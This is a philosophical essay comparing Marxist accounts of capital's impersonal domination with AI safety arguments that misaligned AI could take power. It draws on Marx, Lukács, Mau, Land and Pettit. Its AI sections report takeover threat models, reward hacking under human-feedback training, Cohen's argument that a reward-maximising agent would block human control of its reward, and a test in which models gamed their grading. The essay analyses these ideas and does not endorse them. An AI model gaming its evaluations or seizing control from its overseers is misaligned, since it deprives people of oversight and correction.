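# Capital and Misaligned AI as Sources of Domination: Does Machine Agency Make a Difference of Kind?

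## The dispute over whether AI domination is new

Karl Marx and his followers argue that capital rules the people who live under it, even though it consists only of relations between those people and lasts only because of what they do. Many AI safety researchers fear that AI systems with goals nobody intended could take power from humanity in pursuing them. The two fears sound alike, and some people on the left conclude that they are the same fear, and that capitalism is already the runaway machine. Others reply that a machine able to act for itself would dominate people in a way that capital never could.

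In this dispute, domination means being persistently subject to a power that one does not control. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master may turn cruel and the slave has no way to prevent it. Philosophers disagree about whether the power has to belong to an agent, meaning something that represents its surroundings, has goals, and selects actions because they promote those goals. A slave master is clearly an agent, so the dispute is about whether something like a labour market can dominate anyone.

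### Capital, wage labour and competition

Marx held that capital is wealth that its owner invests to get back more wealth, and that wealth can serve this purpose only because some people own the means of production and others do not. Economists of his day defined capital as the product of past labour that serves as a means to new production. Marx objected in *Wage Labour and Capital* that a cotton-spinning machine becomes capital only under certain conditions. A machine that a family uses to spin its own yarn is a tool, but it becomes capital if a mill owner hires people to run it and sells the yarn for more than it cost to make.

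Those others live by wage labour: they sell their capacity to work to someone who owns a workplace. They are legally free to quit any particular employer, but they need some employer because they have no other way to pay for food and rent. The political philosopher Cordelli (2026), in *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, summarises a current version of this complaint, known as radical republicanism. On this view, ownership lets some people control the labour of others unilaterally, and non-owners must work for owners in order to subsist. This differs from the liberal complaint that capitalism distributes wealth unjustly, because even well-paid workers could be dependent in this way.

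Competition binds the owners too. Suppose a mill owner would like to double wages. Rival mills that do not double theirs can sell yarn more cheaply, and the generous owner loses customers and in the end the mill. The owner therefore holds wages down, buys faster machines and puts the profit back into the business, which forces the rivals to do likewise. Nobody gives the order. Marxists describe this as impersonal domination, domination by a social logic such as market competition and not by any particular person's will. It also renews itself. In the notebooks that became the *Grundrisse*, Marx traces how the new value that workers produce goes back into production as fresh capital, so that the conditions they face appear as the results of their own work. (Marx's name for mistaking such social powers for natural properties of things is fetishism; later Marxists also speak of reification, the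 process by which a relation between people takes the form of a thing.)

### The safety thesis

An AI system is misaligned when it acts on goals its developers or users did not intend. According to the safety thesis, advanced AI systems may have such goals and take power from humanity in pursuing them.

The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, sets out the usual argument that AI systems might take power from humans. Some future systems will be goal-driven, either because developers find it useful to give a system a goal or because the trait emerges in training. Money, computing capacity and political influence help with almost any goal, so these systems will tend to seek them whatever their final goals are. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that those final goals are good, so nobody can assume that they include any concern for people. Such systems may also outnumber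 humans, outperform them in many fields and already run much of the economy and the armed forces by the time they try to take power, so they might succeed. Bales takes the argument seriously but does not quite accept it, and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because some steps in the argument look doubtful and partly because people will act to reduce the risk. The argument does not depend on AI being conscious, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the belief that only a conscious AI could pose a threat as a common misconception.

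Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, was much less guarded in November 2026. He told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). According to the published transcript, he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and call the shots on Earth as humans do today, and in which anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

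Christiano said that no quantitative model or reference class exists for a catastrophic loss of control, and that any number expresses a subjective opinion. Christiano put the risk at something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and lower, though still exceptionally high, with realistic policy responses. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September Christiano had put the chance at 4% within one year and 15% within three. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) summarises a November interview in which the one-year risk looked more like 10% than 1%. Christiano gave reasons to expect faster progress, including how AI systems perform on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, but estimates that can double in two months are a weak basis for planning.

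The reason for the warning matters more here than the number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped to invent, people rate a model's answers, and training shifts the model toward answers that rate well, using the ratings as a proxy for helpfulness. If a false answer pleases the rater as much as a true one, training does not favour the true one, and if cheating scores better than honest work, training favours cheating. Field reports this complaint from the lectures, that training gives models an incentive to score highly on a task and does not teach them to help people.

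In *The loss of control of AI*, a talk at the University of Maryland, Cohen (2026) gave an argument that connects gaming a test to overthrowing a government. An agent that learns by maximising its long-term reward has an incentive to secure complete control over that reward, if it can do so confidently, and complete control requires blocking human control. On this account, people matter to the system because they can change its reward, and it need not hate them or desire power for its own sake.

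### The resemblance

Christiano called it "peculiar" that people could write some code, run it, and end up in conflict with their own programs. A Marxist could say the same of the economy, where people build the mills and sign the contracts and then find that they cannot afford to stop.

The comparison between capitalism and misaligned AI does not depend on Marxism. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, a newsletter essay that prefers markets to central planning, treats AI alignment as a special case of an alignment problem in capitalism. It begins with Nick Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment, in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns the Earth into paperclip factories, and compares this to the sale of the opioid OxyContin. Purdue Pharma played down the drug's potential for addiction, doctors kept prescribing it, and pharmacies kept filling the prescriptions. McKinsey consultants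 proposed paying distributors a rebate for each customer who overdosed. These people did not need to conspire, because they all had parallel incentives to sell something that customers would pay for. Customers would pay for the drug even when it was bad for them, so the incentive to sell it led to harm, much as the AI's goal of making paperclips leads it to destroy other things people value.

A reader of the essay objected that nothing had malfunctioned. The market had supplied what customers wanted, as it is supposed to, and the problem was that what they wanted wasn't good for them. This objection has some force against the analogy between capitalism and misaligned AI, because an AI system is misaligned relative to somebody's intention, and it is hard to say whose intention capitalism departs from. But the essay briefly mentions a more interesting difference. Businesses have had to rely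 on people to set and carry out their policies, and those people's consciences have sometimes acted as a check. It is unclear whether that check will remain effective when AI replaces some of them.

### The argument for novelty

*Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) briefly argues that something new is at stake because Marx expected automation to abolish wage labour but did not foresee non-human economic agents controlling capital. But what Marx foresaw is a historical matter, and a Marxist could extend the theory to cover such agents. A stronger argument concerns how the domination works.

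1. Capital dominates only through human action.
2. A misaligned AI system could hold goals and act on them itself.
3. Whether domination passes through human action is a difference of kind.
4. So the safety thesis is not a critique of capitalism under another name.

The opioid case illustrates premise 1, because the profit motive could not have led to any pill sales without sales staff, doctors and pharmacists. The premise would fail if capital could run on something other than people, as the theorists Poliks and Trillo say it can. They describe capital as "an algorithmic germ" that silicon could house as well as humans can, in a passage quoted in an e-flux review. On this view, machines trading with machines would still be capital, and capital might next run on advanced AI. Marxists who accept this reply, though, would have to give up the idea that capital is a relation between owners and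 workers.

*Capital as Artificial Intelligence* (2024) characterises capital as a "historical agential system" that includes large language models. This looks like a similar challenge, but it can be compatible with Premise 1. A firm arguably has goals of its own but acts only through its members and equipment, and capital might be an agent in the same way. The paper is a problem for any version of the argument in which AI has agency and capital has none.

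Premise 2 is only that an AI system *could* act on goals of its own, so good behaviour today does not refute it. In December 2026, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported a test by the security startup Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its grading 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1% of the time. Such rates are relevant to how likely misalignment is to cause trouble. To refute the premise, a critic has to show that AI systems cannot have goals in the relevant sense, that their goals will always really be someone else's, or that they will always need people to carry out those goals. The writer Ted Chiang's remark that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism suggests the second argument.

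Bales discusses an objection of the first sort, drawn from the philosopher John Haugeland, that a thing must "give a damn" to have goals, which requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales answers that future systems might meet this condition, and that a weaker sort of goal-directedness may be enough to raise the worry. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) challenge the premise on different grounds. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that speculative and human-like pictures of AI prevail, while few papers consider infrastructure, politics or the power of the big technology companies. This is a fair criticism of the papers, but it does not show that AI systems lack goals, and they searched for papers in September 2024, before the incidents that alarmed Christiano.

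The argument depends most on premise 3, which has the least support. A dictator has goals and acts on them but rules only through soldiers, clerks and informers. A dictator's domination therefore passes through human action, just as capital's does, yet most people would hesitate to put dictators and markets in one category. Whether a power belongs to an agent is a separate question from whether it needs people's cooperation. Dictatorship and capital both need cooperation, but dictatorship has an agent, while capital, on the usual Marxist account, has no single one. A misaligned AI in charge of automated factories and weapons would be an agent that might not need human cooperation at all. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that not needing cooperation changes the kind of domination.

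A critic of the claim that AI domination is new could argue that kinds of domination depend on the position of the dominated, who are equally unfree whether or not humans carry it out. Some definitions favour the critic. Bales uses "domination" for illegitimate power over others, roughly the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, and doesn't mention the means. A defender has to name something important that changes when domination no longer needs people to carry it out. The obvious candidate is refusal, because workers can stop a mill by striking only if the mill needs workers.

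Whether or not all three premises hold, the argument does not show how likely an AI takeover is. An AI system could seize power regardless of how philosophers classed its rule in relation to that of capital.

### Cause, holder and remedy

Much of the dispute persists because the parties are answering different questions. They may ask what causes a danger, what would hold the power if it came about, or what would remove it. The four-step argument is about what would hold the power, but critics often reply with a point about what causes the danger.

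People who blame capitalism for the danger from AI often have a good point. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosts the Toronto lectures, as saying that the law requires AI companies to try to maximise profits for shareholders but does not require them "to not wipe out human beings". Hinton adds that Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety, must raise money to compete and finds it very hard to keep to its original purpose. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano, in the second Toronto lecture, noted the risks of not using AI when other people, companies and nations do. The mill owner was in the same position. Capitalism may not be the whole cause, since states compete as well, and a public laboratory that trained its models for high ratings would face the same gap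 between ratings and help. But even someone who blames the profit motive for the danger can consistently think that the resulting power would belong to machines.

Bales distinguishes three ways humanity might lose power, which bear on who would hold it afterward. A group of people might use AI to seize power from everyone else, AI systems might seize it, or the world might become so complex that humans can no longer shape what happens, which is close to what researchers call gradual disempowerment. A critique of capitalism fits the first case very well, because owners of AI would rule non-owners. It fits an AI takeover much less well, because the owners would lose power along with everyone else.

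Remedies do not simply follow from causes either. The LessWrong post *capitalism is only the first of our problems* discusses proposals to tax AI and share the proceeds, or to spread ownership of AI tools before the market divides the gains, then turns to a worry that its author ranks well above the fate of capitalism. Such measures change who receives the income and who owns the systems, but a misaligned system would remain misaligned even if a workers' cooperative owned it. Cohen lists technical remedies, including systems that imitate humans and systems that consider only the near future, but adds that they appear unavoidably to make AI less capable. A developer who adopts them when others do not therefore falls behind, so Cohen expects the world to need international coordination to avoid a race to the bottom. Restraining competition between developers might thus prevent a takeover, but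 it would do little to reverse one, because by then the power would no longer depend on what the competitors did.

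## How capital rules people through their own actions

Premise 1 of the argument for novelty, that capital dominates only through human action, goes back to Marx's account of buying and selling. *Capital Volume One* (1867) begins with the commodity, a thing people make in order to sell. The opening chapter ends with a short section on what Marx calls the fetishism of commodities, and Marxist theories of impersonal domination still start from that section.

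### What people do when they exchange things

In a market economy, producers work separately. A weaver decides how much linen to make without consulting the tailor, and they meet only when they trade. If they trade 20 yards of linen for one coat, they treat the linen and the coat as equal, although the goods look different and serve different purposes. According to Marx, their common feature is that both took human labour to make. By trading at that rate, the weaver and the tailor also treat a certain amount of weaving as equal to a certain amount of tailoring.

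Marx argues that people equate two pieces of work by exchanging the results, and that they need not have this in mind when they do it. "We are not aware of this, nevertheless we do it," he writes. They do not have to judge the work to be worth the same before they make the exchange.

Once custom has settled the rate at which linen exchanges for other goods, that rate starts to look like a property of the linen itself. A ton of iron and two ounces of gold seem equal in value just as a pound of iron and a pound of gold are equal in weight, although weight is a physical property and nobody could find the value of gold by examining it. Marx compares this to religion, in which people treat figures they have imagined as independent beings.

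The mistake would matter less if values did not change. Suppose that other weavers get a loom that makes linen in half the time, and they halve their prices. The first weaver works as hard and as well as before, but 20 yards of linen now buy only half a coat. Other weavers caused this, but the first weaver experiences it as a fall in the price of linen. Marx argues that producers see what they do to one another as something that goods do, and that the goods "rule the producers instead of being ruled by them".

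Marx also believed that the labour time needed to make a commodity determines its value. Most economists now reject this theory, and the media theorist Degen (2026), in *Mind Control Without Controller*, acknowledges that the theory is controversial while defending Marx's account of fetishism. Premise 1 needs only the weaker claim that prices result from what many people do and that hardly anyone can set them alone, which an economist with no sympathy for Marx could accept.

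### Why understanding does not dissolve the fetish

Marx thought that seeing through the fetish would not free people from it. He compared discovering the source of value to the chemists' discovery that air is a mixture of gases, which left the atmosphere as it was.

This is because fetishism is only partly a mistaken belief. An argument could correct the belief that value belongs to things by nature, but producers in a market would still deal with one another through their products. Marx says that their relations appear to them "as what they really are". A weaver who has read *Capital* must still sell linen at the going price. Similarly, everyone knows that a banknote is a piece of paper, but they still need money to buy things.

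Marx thought that a different way of organising work would dissolve the fetish. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, keeps a ledger of how long each product takes him and knows that his goods come from his own labour. A medieval serf knows exactly how much labour goes to the lord. If free people owned the means of production in common and worked to a plan, their relations to one another and to their products would be equally plain to them.

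Marx did not equate fetishism with domination, as his example of the serf shows. The serf sees the situation clearly but is still dominated by a particular lord. In a market, people are subject to the outcome of their own dealings, and they could escape it only by producing differently, which nobody can do alone. Capital depends on what people do collectively, and one person's actions hardly affect it, so premise 1 does not imply that an individual could end capital's power by declining to take part. If a weaver stops selling linen, the weaver goes hungry and the linen trade continues.

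### Lukács on reification

In *History & Class Consciousness*, the Hungarian philosopher Lukács (1923) extended Marx's analysis from goods to all of life under capitalism. Lukács writes that in reification, a relation between people acquires a "phantom objectivity", an independence so complete that it hides the relation.

Lukács distinguishes an objective and a subjective side. Objectively, people face a world of commodities whose movements follow laws. They can discover these laws and profit from them, but they cannot change the process by acting on what they know. For example, a grain dealer who foresees a fall in prices can avoid losses by selling early, but this does not stop the fall and probably hastens it.

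Subjectively, people's own activity becomes a commodity. Lukács was writing in the heyday of Taylorism, the practice of breaking a job into simple operations and timing each one. In a factory run this way, the worker's personal qualities count mainly as sources of error. The work follows a system that existed before the worker arrived, and the worker's attitude toward it becomes "contemplative", more like a spectator's than that of someone in charge.

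Trade and drudgery are much older than capitalism. Lukács mentions canal building in Egypt and the mines of Rome, where masses of people did standardised work under brutal conditions. But those societies organised most of their production in other ways. On Lukács's account, reification requires a society to meet nearly all its needs by buying and selling, so that what happens to the worker becomes typical of everyone. He regards the difference between such a society and one with occasional trade as one of quality, not just one of quantity.

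Lukács goes too far in describing the process as impervious to human intervention. Workers have always bargained with foremen over the pace of work, or quietly slowed it down. Degen concedes that accounts this abstract leave out workers' resistance. Lukács is more convincing about individuals, who mostly have to accept the market as it is.

### Money that returns as more money

Not all exchange involves capital. A peasant who sells corn and uses the money to buy clothes has exchanged one commodity for another, which Marx writes as C–M–C (commodity–money–commodity). The transaction ends when the peasant has the clothes. Chapter 4 of Marx's *Capital Volume One* contrasts this with a merchant who buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. This is M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum M plus an increase ΔM, here £10, which Marx calls surplus value.

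Unlike a need for clothes, M–C–M′ has no limit. The £110 at the end differs from the £100 at the beginning only in amount, so the merchant's reason for turning £100 into £110 is an equally good reason for turning £110 into £121. After ten rounds at the same rate, the merchant has about £259 and is no nearer to finishing. If the merchant spends the money on dinners or locks it in a chest, it stops being capital.

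A merchant may profit by buying from someone who sells too cheaply, but this can't explain profit across a whole economy, because one trader's gain is another's loss. Marx traced economy-wide profit to labour. In Degen's summary of the theory, employers pay workers enough to live on and keep the whole value of what the workers produce.

Marx says that an owner of money functions as a capitalist, or "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will", only in so far as getting more wealth is the sole motive of their actions. So personification describes a role, and a person can occupy it without being the sort of person it calls for. Degen points out that entrepreneurs may sincerely believe that their product is good for society. They must still compete with each other, and Degen quotes Marx's remark that competition confronts each capitalist with the laws of capitalist production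 as external laws.

The same chapter contains the phrase that has posed the most difficulty for premise 1. Marx writes that value passes from money into commodities and back, growing as it goes, and so becomes an "automatic subject". (The old English translation has the milder "automatically active character".) He says that value has acquired the "occult quality" of adding to itself, and that it lays golden eggs. Taken literally, this would mean that value acts of its own accord and human traders merely carry it about.

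### Mute compulsion

People keep capital moving even though the results are bad for many of them. The usual explanations are that the state forces them to or that they have come to believe in the system. In *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations*, the Danish philosopher Mau (2021) argues that both explanations are true but incomplete. Mau builds a theory on Marx's remark that once capitalism exists, the "mute compulsion of economic relations" secures the capitalist's domination over the worker, and direct violence becomes exceptional. In this theory, violence threatens people's bodies, ideology shapes their beliefs, and economic power alters their surroundings so that they have to act in certain ways to live.

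One source of this power is the separation of most people from the means of life. Feudal lords ruled peasants who had land and tools and could feed themselves, so the lords needed force, or the threat of it, to extract work from them. Employers can instead withhold access to what workers need. Marx contrasts the chains that held the Roman slave with the "invisible threads" that bind the wage labourer. Mau adds that the separation has to reach well beyond wage workers. If a worker's relatives still had enough land to support everyone, the worker could refuse the job. People who cook, clean and raise children without pay depend on capital too, through the wages of someone else in the household.

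Competition is another source of domination, and it affects both owners and workers. Firms that fall behind the average in their trade lose money, so the average becomes a standard they have to meet. Workers compete with one another and with the unemployed. When business booms, demand for labour raises wages, but higher wages slow investment, which puts people out of work and brings wages down again. Those who still have jobs then find it risky to refuse longer hours.

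Finally, owners remake production itself, which Marx calls real subsumption. A merchant might first supply yarn to cottage weavers who work as they always have, and those weavers could fairly easily return to working for themselves. Returning is much harder once the owner has moved the work into a factory and split it into small operations. A worker who has spent ten years on one operation cannot make a whole cloth, and owns no loom that could compete with the factory's. Mau finds the same pattern in farming that relies on purchased seed and fertiliser, and in supply chains that scatter the stages of production around the world. A region that makes only parts of products might struggle to leave the world market.

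The power of capital helps create the conditions it depends on. Owners can reorganise work because workers depend on them, and the reorganisation makes workers more dependent.

Premise 1 means that capital would stop growing, and would before long stop dominating anyone, if people stopped working, trading and enforcing property rights. This is consistent with the mechanism just described, in which power resides in factories and container ports and so seems to work through things. A port moves no containers unless people operate it, and an idle factory makes no profit. The premise still allows that some constraints hold when nobody is acting, as with a worker who can no longer weave a whole cloth. It includes enforcement because Mau accepts that mute compulsion presupposes a state. The main reason hungry people do not take over an empty mill is that the police would remove them.

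### A worked example

A mill makes 20,000 units of cloth a year at a cost of £9 each. A rival lengthens the working day without raising pay, which lets it sell the same cloth for £8.50. The owner of the first mill thinks longer hours are cruel and refuses to follow.

If the owner keeps the price above £9, customers go to the rival. If the owner matches the rival's price, the mill loses 50p on every unit, or £10,000 a year. A reserve of £50,000 covers these losses for five years. After that, the mill closes or passes to someone who will run it differently.

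| Year | Loss in the year | Reserve left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10,000 | £40,000 |
| 2 | £10,000 | £30,000 |
| 3 | £10,000 | £20,000 |
| 4 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| 5 | £10,000 | £0 |

This calculation does not depend on the owner's motives. A greedy owner would lengthen the day at once and a kind one might hold out for five years, but after five years every mill still trading has long hours. Competition has by then driven out the kinder owners, so an observer who visited only then might wrongly conclude that mill owners in general are greedy. A workers' cooperative would face the same losses, and its members would have to vote either to work longer or to pay themselves less. If wages make up half of the mill's annual cost of £180,000, a pay cut of about 11% would close the gap.

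The compulsion has limits. An owner with a reserve of £500,000 could hold out for fifty years, and an owner whose cloth was noticeably better might charge more for it. A legal limit on the working day would also remove the rival's advantage if it applied to every mill and inspectors enforced it. People acting together through a legislature can change what each of them must do to compete.

Everything that happens to the mill results from someone's actions. The rival lengthens the day, the rival's workers turn up for it, shopkeepers buy the cheaper cloth, and eventually a bank calls in a loan. None of them has to intend to ruin the first owner, and most have never heard of the mill. In this sense, capital rules people through their own actions. The example supports premise 1, but it does not settle whether the whole arrangement might itself be an agent that acts through all these people.

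### Is capital itself an agent?

Many recent Marxists have taken the phrase "automatic subject" literally. Micaloni (2024), in *Automatic subject*, describes the analogy between capital and a subject as a widely shared assumption in the critical literature. The best-known version of this analogy comes from the historian Moishe Postone, who drew on the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. Very roughly, a subject in Hegel's sense is something that becomes what it is by turning into something else and then returning to itself. Capital fits this description fairly well, since money turns into cotton and machines and then back into more money.

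Postone was also correcting Lukács, who held that the working class was the subject of history. In Lukács's view, workers make the social world without knowing it, and could take charge of it if they understood what they were doing. *Capital as subject and the existence of labor* (2016), a blog essay, describes Postone as reversing this view by making capital the subject instead of the workers. The essay argues that both are partly right but that Lukács is more right, because labour is the active element in production and capital consists of past labour.

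*Mute Compulsion* (Mau 2019) collects several such readings. Postone calls capital a subject, but a "blind" one without self-consciousness. Chris Arthur holds that capital also has consciousness, in the persons of the capitalists. Stavros Tombazos describes capital as a living organism with a body, a soul and a will of its own.

Mau rejects them all, partly on textual grounds. Marx calls capital an "automatic subject" when describing how it appears in buying and selling, or in the form of interest, where money seems to produce more money and the work behind the gain is hidden. So the phrase describes the fetish. Marx also removed the word "subject" from the chapter in the French edition. This is fairly good evidence about what Marx meant, but Mau admits that Marx could have been wrong and that capital's likeness to Hegel's subject is more than an appearance.

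A further objection is that capital lacks the freedom of Hegel's subject, which can set aside any of its particular aims, even staying alive. Capital can do only one thing, which is to grow, and if it stops growing it stops being capital. The objection may count against Postone, but it should not persuade anyone who uses the ordinary definition of an agent, which requires goals but not the freedom to give them up. An AI system that could never give up the goal of making paperclips would also fail Hegel's test, but it could still be a dangerous agent.

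Mau's other argument is better. Capital consists of purchases and sales, and, as Marx observed, commodities cannot take themselves to market. Mau therefore treats capital as an emergent property of social relations. An emergent property belongs to a whole because of how its parts are organised, and it can have effects that no part has separately. A traffic jam, for example, delays every driver in it, although it consists only of the drivers and their positions on the road. By treating capital this way, Mau can say that it has real causal power without attributing a mind to it. Mau also rejects the definition used by followers of the sociologist Bruno Latour, who call anything that makes a difference an agent, because that definition would include the weather as well as capital.

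Suppose the two mills both used to sell at £9.50 a unit with costs of £9, so that on 40,000 units they made £20,000 a year between them. Longer hours cut the rival's cost to £8.10. By selling at £8.50, the rival hopes to capture all the sales and make £16,000 a year instead of £10,000. But the first owner eventually gives in, lengthens the day too and charges the same price. If total sales have not changed, the two mills now make £16,000 between them, less than the £20,000 they made before. A single agent that controlled both mills and wanted capital to grow would have lengthened the hours and left the price at £9.50, for a profit of £56,000. Although each owner selected an action because it promoted a goal, nothing selected the outcome for capital as a whole.

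A defender of capital's agency could reply that agents often act against their own interests, that people with conflicting desires are still agents, and that prices combine information from millions of people, so markets do represent their surroundings in a way. This reply deserves consideration because the boundary between an agent and a system that merely behaves like one is vague. But the market seems closer to evolution, which produces well-adapted animals without aiming to. Mau argues that crises leave the surviving firms more profitable, and bankruptcies may do the same without anyone or anything causing them for that purpose.

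*Capital as Artificial Intelligence* approaches the question with mathematics borrowed from reinforcement learning. The model divides capital into units, and an agent such as a person, a company or a nation controls some set of units U. The goal of the agent from time τ onward is to maximise

π_U = Σ_{t≥τ} Σ_{x∈U} γ^t r_x^t,

where r_x^t is the return on unit x at time t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later returns count. In words, each agent tries to get as much capital as it can, with distant gains usually counting for less. Capital as a whole has no such formula. Its course is simply the combined result of what all the agents do with their shares, so the model is closer to Mau's position than the paper's title suggests. And because the model assumes that agents of capital pursue accumulation, it cannot be evidence that they do. It does allow for departures, since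 the paper holds that people can also act on values that resist measurement, such as ethical ones, while AI systems cannot.

These disagreements do little to undermine premise 1, since on any of these accounts one can call capital a subject and still hold that it dominates only through what people do. On Mau's reading, the premise is true almost by definition, because an emergent property of relations among people cannot outlast the people. Postone, too, accepts that capital consists of social relations that have taken on an objective form, and Mau describes their disagreement as partly terminological. In Arthur's version, capitalists must do capital's thinking. Degen keeps the phrase "automatic subject" but insists that value is ultimately a product of human agency and not a non-human actor.

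### Nick Land and capitalism as AI

The British philosopher Nick Land makes a much more radical claim, which is roughly that capitalism and AI are headed for the same place because they are the same process. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) told a conference that the identity named in the title, where *teleological* means concerning ends or purposes, was the one question that had guided everything of interest to Land for twenty years. The essay *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence* stresses that Land uses the two terms for the same thing and does not intend an analogy.

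Land left a post at the University of Warwick in 1998 and later moved to Shanghai. D'Ancona writes in *Nick Land the dark magus of AI* that these ideas have become more consequential as public debate about AI has grown. Land had already described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future in a 1993 essay. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land's concept of capital, traces the idea of an AI that is alien to humanity back to Kant and the French theorists Deleuze and Guattari, and finds Land's interpretation of Deleuze and Guattari problematic.

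The central idea is positive feedback. Profits pay for better machines, which bring in more profits to spend on better machines. Land argues in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* that capital revolutionises itself more thoroughly than any revolution from outside could. People take part in this process for as long as they are necessary to it, and Land thinks they will not always be.

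If Land is right, capital has so far worked through people only because nothing else could buy, sell and invent. AI would remove that limitation, so premise 1 would describe only a stage in capital's development. The argument for novelty would then fail altogether, since an AI that ruled without human help would be a later form of capital. *Capital as Artificial Intelligence* grants in a footnote that a fully automated capital, no longer dependent on humanity, is "not an impossibility".

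Whether capital could exist without people depends on which part of Marx's theory one keeps. Two automated firms that traded with each other and reinvested the proceeds would satisfy his formula M–C–M′, even if every human being had died. But Marx explains the extra money by workers' labor, and that explanation would not apply to these firms. A Marxist can therefore deny that they are capitalist, while Land can cite the formula to argue that they are.

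But Land's identity claim is hard to apply to the kind of AI takeover that safety researchers usually describe. An AI that seized the world's factories and ran them by command would not need to buy or sell anything. It would have no competitors and no need to turn money into more money, and its only goal might be to make paperclips. Its rule would not fit M–C–M′, let alone Marx's account of wage labour. Land could still call it capitalism by using the word for any process whose growth drives further growth, but that definition would also include a bacterial colony.

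## Whether domination needs an agent

Hardly anyone would say that snow dominates a village at the foot of a steep mountain, even though the village is persistently subject to a power it does not control. The obvious way to exclude such cases from the definition of domination is to require that the power belong to an agent. This may also exclude capital, since it is doubtful that capital is an agent, but it would not obviously exclude an AI system with goals of its own. Whether capital and AI both dominate therefore depends on exactly what domination means, which political philosophers have debated since the 1990s.

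### Pettit's definition

The most influential definition comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived the Roman idea that a free person is someone without a master. On Pettit's account, which Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, takes as a starting point, A dominates B to the extent that:

1. A has the capacity to interfere with B,
2. A can do so arbitrarily, and
3. the interference would affect certain choices that B is in a position to make.

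Interference means removing an option, replacing it with a worse one or misrepresenting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates all three with a bicycle. Wrecking someone's bicycle removes the option of riding it, slashing a tyre replaces that option with riding after a repair, and telling a gullible cyclist that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents it. Interference must also be more or less intentional. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) points out that a passenger who unknowingly takes a stranger's favourite seat on the metro upsets the stranger's plans but does them no injustice.

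Power is arbitrary if its holder can use it at will, without having to consider the interests or opinions of the people affected. Even an official who always decides wisely has arbitrary power if nobody could challenge a foolish decision. By contrast, a law that citizens can contest and repeal may interfere with them without dominating them.

Pettit defines domination by the capacity to interfere, which separates him from liberals who define freedom as the absence of interference. On his view even a kind slaveholder dominates, because every option open to an enslaved person depends on the owner not minding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit thinks that good character cannot reduce domination, and that only outside checks or an inner obstacle as disabling as a deep-seated neurosis can.

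Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett hold that only agents can dominate. They treat domination as a complaint against other people, and say that weather and disease dominate only metaphorically. A group can dominate if its members have organised themselves to act together. Students who have agreed to drive a professor off campus after the next surprise quiz might qualify, but a class that merely dislikes the professor does not. Without a restriction like this, everyone would always be dominated by the crowd that might gang up on them, and complaining about domination would be pointless.

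On this definition, an employer can dominate a worker, and a firm may be able to if it is organised enough to count as an agent. Capital as a whole can dominate only if it has intentions. Pettit accepts that workplace law often gives employers the power to dominate, but he holds that such structures only make domination easier and do not themselves dominate.

### In what sense capital's power is impersonal

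Marxists do not always mean the same thing by impersonal domination. Suppose a coffee grower sells 1,000 kilos a year at £3 a kilo, spends £2,000 on growing it and lives on the remaining £1,000. Growers on another continent plant more trees, and the price falls to £1.80. The grower, now losing £200 a year, sells the farm and looks for work on a plantation.

Mau, whose theory of mute compulsion concerns pressures of this sort, distinguishes four senses in which capital's power is impersonal:

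- It is the power of a social logic and does not belong to a person or group. If other people took over every coffee-trading firm tomorrow, growers would still have to sell at a profit.
- Workers are not subject to any particular representative of that logic. The former grower can leave one plantation for another, though not do without all of them.
- Nobody in particular exercises the power in some of its expressions, such as price movements. No one decided that coffee should cost £1.80.
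- It acts on people's surroundings and does not address them directly. No one ordered the grower to sell the farm.

One of these senses can apply without the others. A landowner who drains a neighbour's well to force a sale acts on the neighbour's surroundings, but the landowner is an agent with a plan. In a remote town with one mine, workers depend on a particular employer, who may be under heavy pressure from the world price of copper. Only the claims about a social logic and about who exercises the power count against an agent being behind it.

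Mau also calls the power abstract, in two senses. First, society is ruled by "real abstractions", things such as value that exist only because of how people deal with one another but still constrain them. Second, it is often hard or impossible to recognise the power at work, or to say where and when someone used it. Unlike a police raid, which happens at a particular time and place, cheaper shipping and fertiliser may tie a whole region's farms to the world market so gradually that no one could name the day it happened.

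Pettit could accept nearly all of this and still deny that it amounts to domination. The list explains how the coffee grower lost the farm, but a landslide could also have destroyed the farm without anyone ordering it. A defender of impersonal domination has to explain why the price crash counts as domination, as the slaveholder's power does, when the landslide does not.

### Markets and the people who uphold them

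The political theorist William Clare Roberts, in a reading of Marx summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains how market forces can dominate producers. An enslaved person's judgement counts for little because the master can override it. Market forces can override a producer's judgement in a similar way. Whatever a grower thinks best to plant, it has to be profitable, or more profitable growers will take over the trade. The grower can contest the result only by selling something better or cheaper, which keeps the market going. In an interview with Polychroniou, Roberts said that this impersonal domination "mediates and transforms" the other kinds that people experience and makes capitalist exploitation quite unlike earlier forms.

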